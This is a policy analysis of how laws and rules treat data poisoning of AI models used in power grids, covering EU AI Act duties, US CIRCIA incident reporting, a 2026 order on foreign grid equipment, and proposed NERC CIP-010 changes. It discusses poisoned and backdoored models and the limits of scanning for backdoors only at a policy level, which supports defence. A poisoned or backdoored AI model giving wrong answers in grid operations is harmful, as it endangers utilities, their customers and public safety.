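The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that names data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have suitable measures against evasion and against manipulation of their training data or pre-trained components. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stop it and guard against over-reliance on it.

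These duties apply to a grid model only if it counts as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Its introductory text describes such components as directly protecting equipment or people without being necessary for the system to function, and excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

A model that disconnects an overheating transformer would fit this description, but a network intrusion detector would not, however badly poisoning affected it. A day-ahead forecaster is a doubtful case. It mainly supports planning, but the Act's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people.

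For critical infrastructure systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. A substantial change requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes the provider planned for in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The original plan is therefore very important, because routine retraining that it covers can continue without a new assessment.

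The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its AI components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of learning of it.

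The EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of the training content, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" under the Act must also provide cybersecurity protection for them. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure. Companies should check the current text of the Act before planning around either date.

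### Incident reporting in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and to report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that these duties have not yet begun. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for completing it. The final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November.

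In the meantime, CISA encourages organisations other than federal civilian agencies to report voluntarily. Many utilities also have narrower duties under NERC's CIP-008, which requires them to report certain compromises of covered systems within one hour.

The 2024 proposal does not single out AI models, but it would cover incidents that substantially damage the integrity of an organisation's systems or seriously affect the safety of its operations, including some that begin with a supplier. A poisoned dispatch model that led to unsafe schedules could qualify, while a forecasting model that wasted money for two months probably would not. The final rule may define these terms differently.

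The reporting deadline starts when a utility reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a utility would not be in breach for failing to report a poisoning it had not discovered. But if staff cannot tell a faulty meter from an attack, they may never form that belief, and the incident would not be counted in the statistics. Good records of data and model versions would help them tell the difference.

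On 9 November 2026, CISA introduced a reporting form with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. The form uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, to describe the attacker's behaviour. In its AI guidance, CISA advises security teams to also use ATLAS, a companion catalogue for attacks on AI. Mascellino mentions only ATT&CK in describing the form, so the standard categories may be a poor fit for a utility reporting a poisoned model.

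### The order on foreign grid equipment

On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the high-voltage grid. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), is numbered 14420 in the White House's version and 14421 in the Federal Register's.

The order prohibits a transaction involving foreign equipment only after the Secretary of Energy has determined that the supplier has certain ties to a covered foreign country or company and that the deal poses a serious risk. The Secretary can also set conditions for equipment already in use and, after considering reliability and the supply of secure substitutes, require owners to isolate or replace it. Covered countries include those under US arms restrictions, such as China.

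The order can cover transactions involving software, firmware or digital services associated with covered equipment. Officials may also consider how a supplier delivers updates. A Chinese model inside a substation controller could therefore fall within the order's scope. A general-purpose chatbot in an office probably would not, because the order excludes items with broader uses unrelated to its security concerns. It also excludes local distribution networks, where many AI tools for solar panels and batteries operate.

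In the text, "digital backdoors" are features that let a foreign country reach equipment remotely, not backdoors that a model has learned. A poisoned model on an isolated computer can give wrong answers without anyone connecting to it.

The Department of Energy has 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to publish the detailed rules. Walton (2026) reports in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* that equipment makers have asked for clarity on software whose country of origin is hard to determine. AI models are an extreme case. If an American vendor retrained a Chinese base model on European data and ran it on servers in Texas, it is not obvious whether the model would count as "foreign-produced", because the order defines that term by where an article was manufactured or assembled.

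Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* lists other unsettled questions, including how the order treats equipment assembled in the United States and whether its list of equipment is complete. Power inverters may also fall under separate federal restrictions with a different standard.

### Arguments for and against new rules

One argument for new rules is that the most relevant American guidance is voluntary. A utility that has never practised working without its forecasting model breaks no rule described here, although a failure may also harm its neighbours and customers. Mandatory disclosure would help smaller utilities, which cannot easily negotiate it themselves. A duty to report incidents would also produce some of the data that nobody has now.

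Opponents of a rule aimed at poisoning can point out that its benefit is hard to estimate, because no public source cited so far identifies a poisoned model in use at a utility. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may already have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final CIRCIA rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Utilities cannot judge the result until the rule's text is public.

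Another difficulty is that, according to CISA, international AI standards mostly suit office technology rather than operational technology (OT), and AI decisions can be hard to audit. A law requiring every utility to scan its models for backdoors would depend on a test that does not yet work reliably on many kinds of model. Utilities might then treat a clean scan as proof of safety.

Trabish (2026) reports in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* that industry groups supported the aim of the order on foreign grid components but objected that it restricts products by geography instead of by function and capability. The objection is especially strong for AI, since a model from a trusted country can learn from poisoned public data. Origin still matters if a government can force a supplier to send a harmful update, so a sensible rule would consider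 origin as well as function and capability.

A narrow change to CIP-010 is better justified than a broad new law on AI. NERC could add a model's version to the baseline and require operators to test the model's answers before putting an update into service. This would catch careless updates as well as malicious ones, so it would be useful even if attacks are rare.

The burden would fall mainly on utilities that retrain often. A utility that retrains a model every week would need 52 approvals a year, and might keep an outdated model to avoid the paperwork. NERC could prevent this by letting a utility approve a retraining procedure once, with limits on how far the new model's outputs may differ from the old one's. Hosted models would still need a separate rule requiring vendors to notify utilities of changes, because a utility cannot test a change it does not know about.
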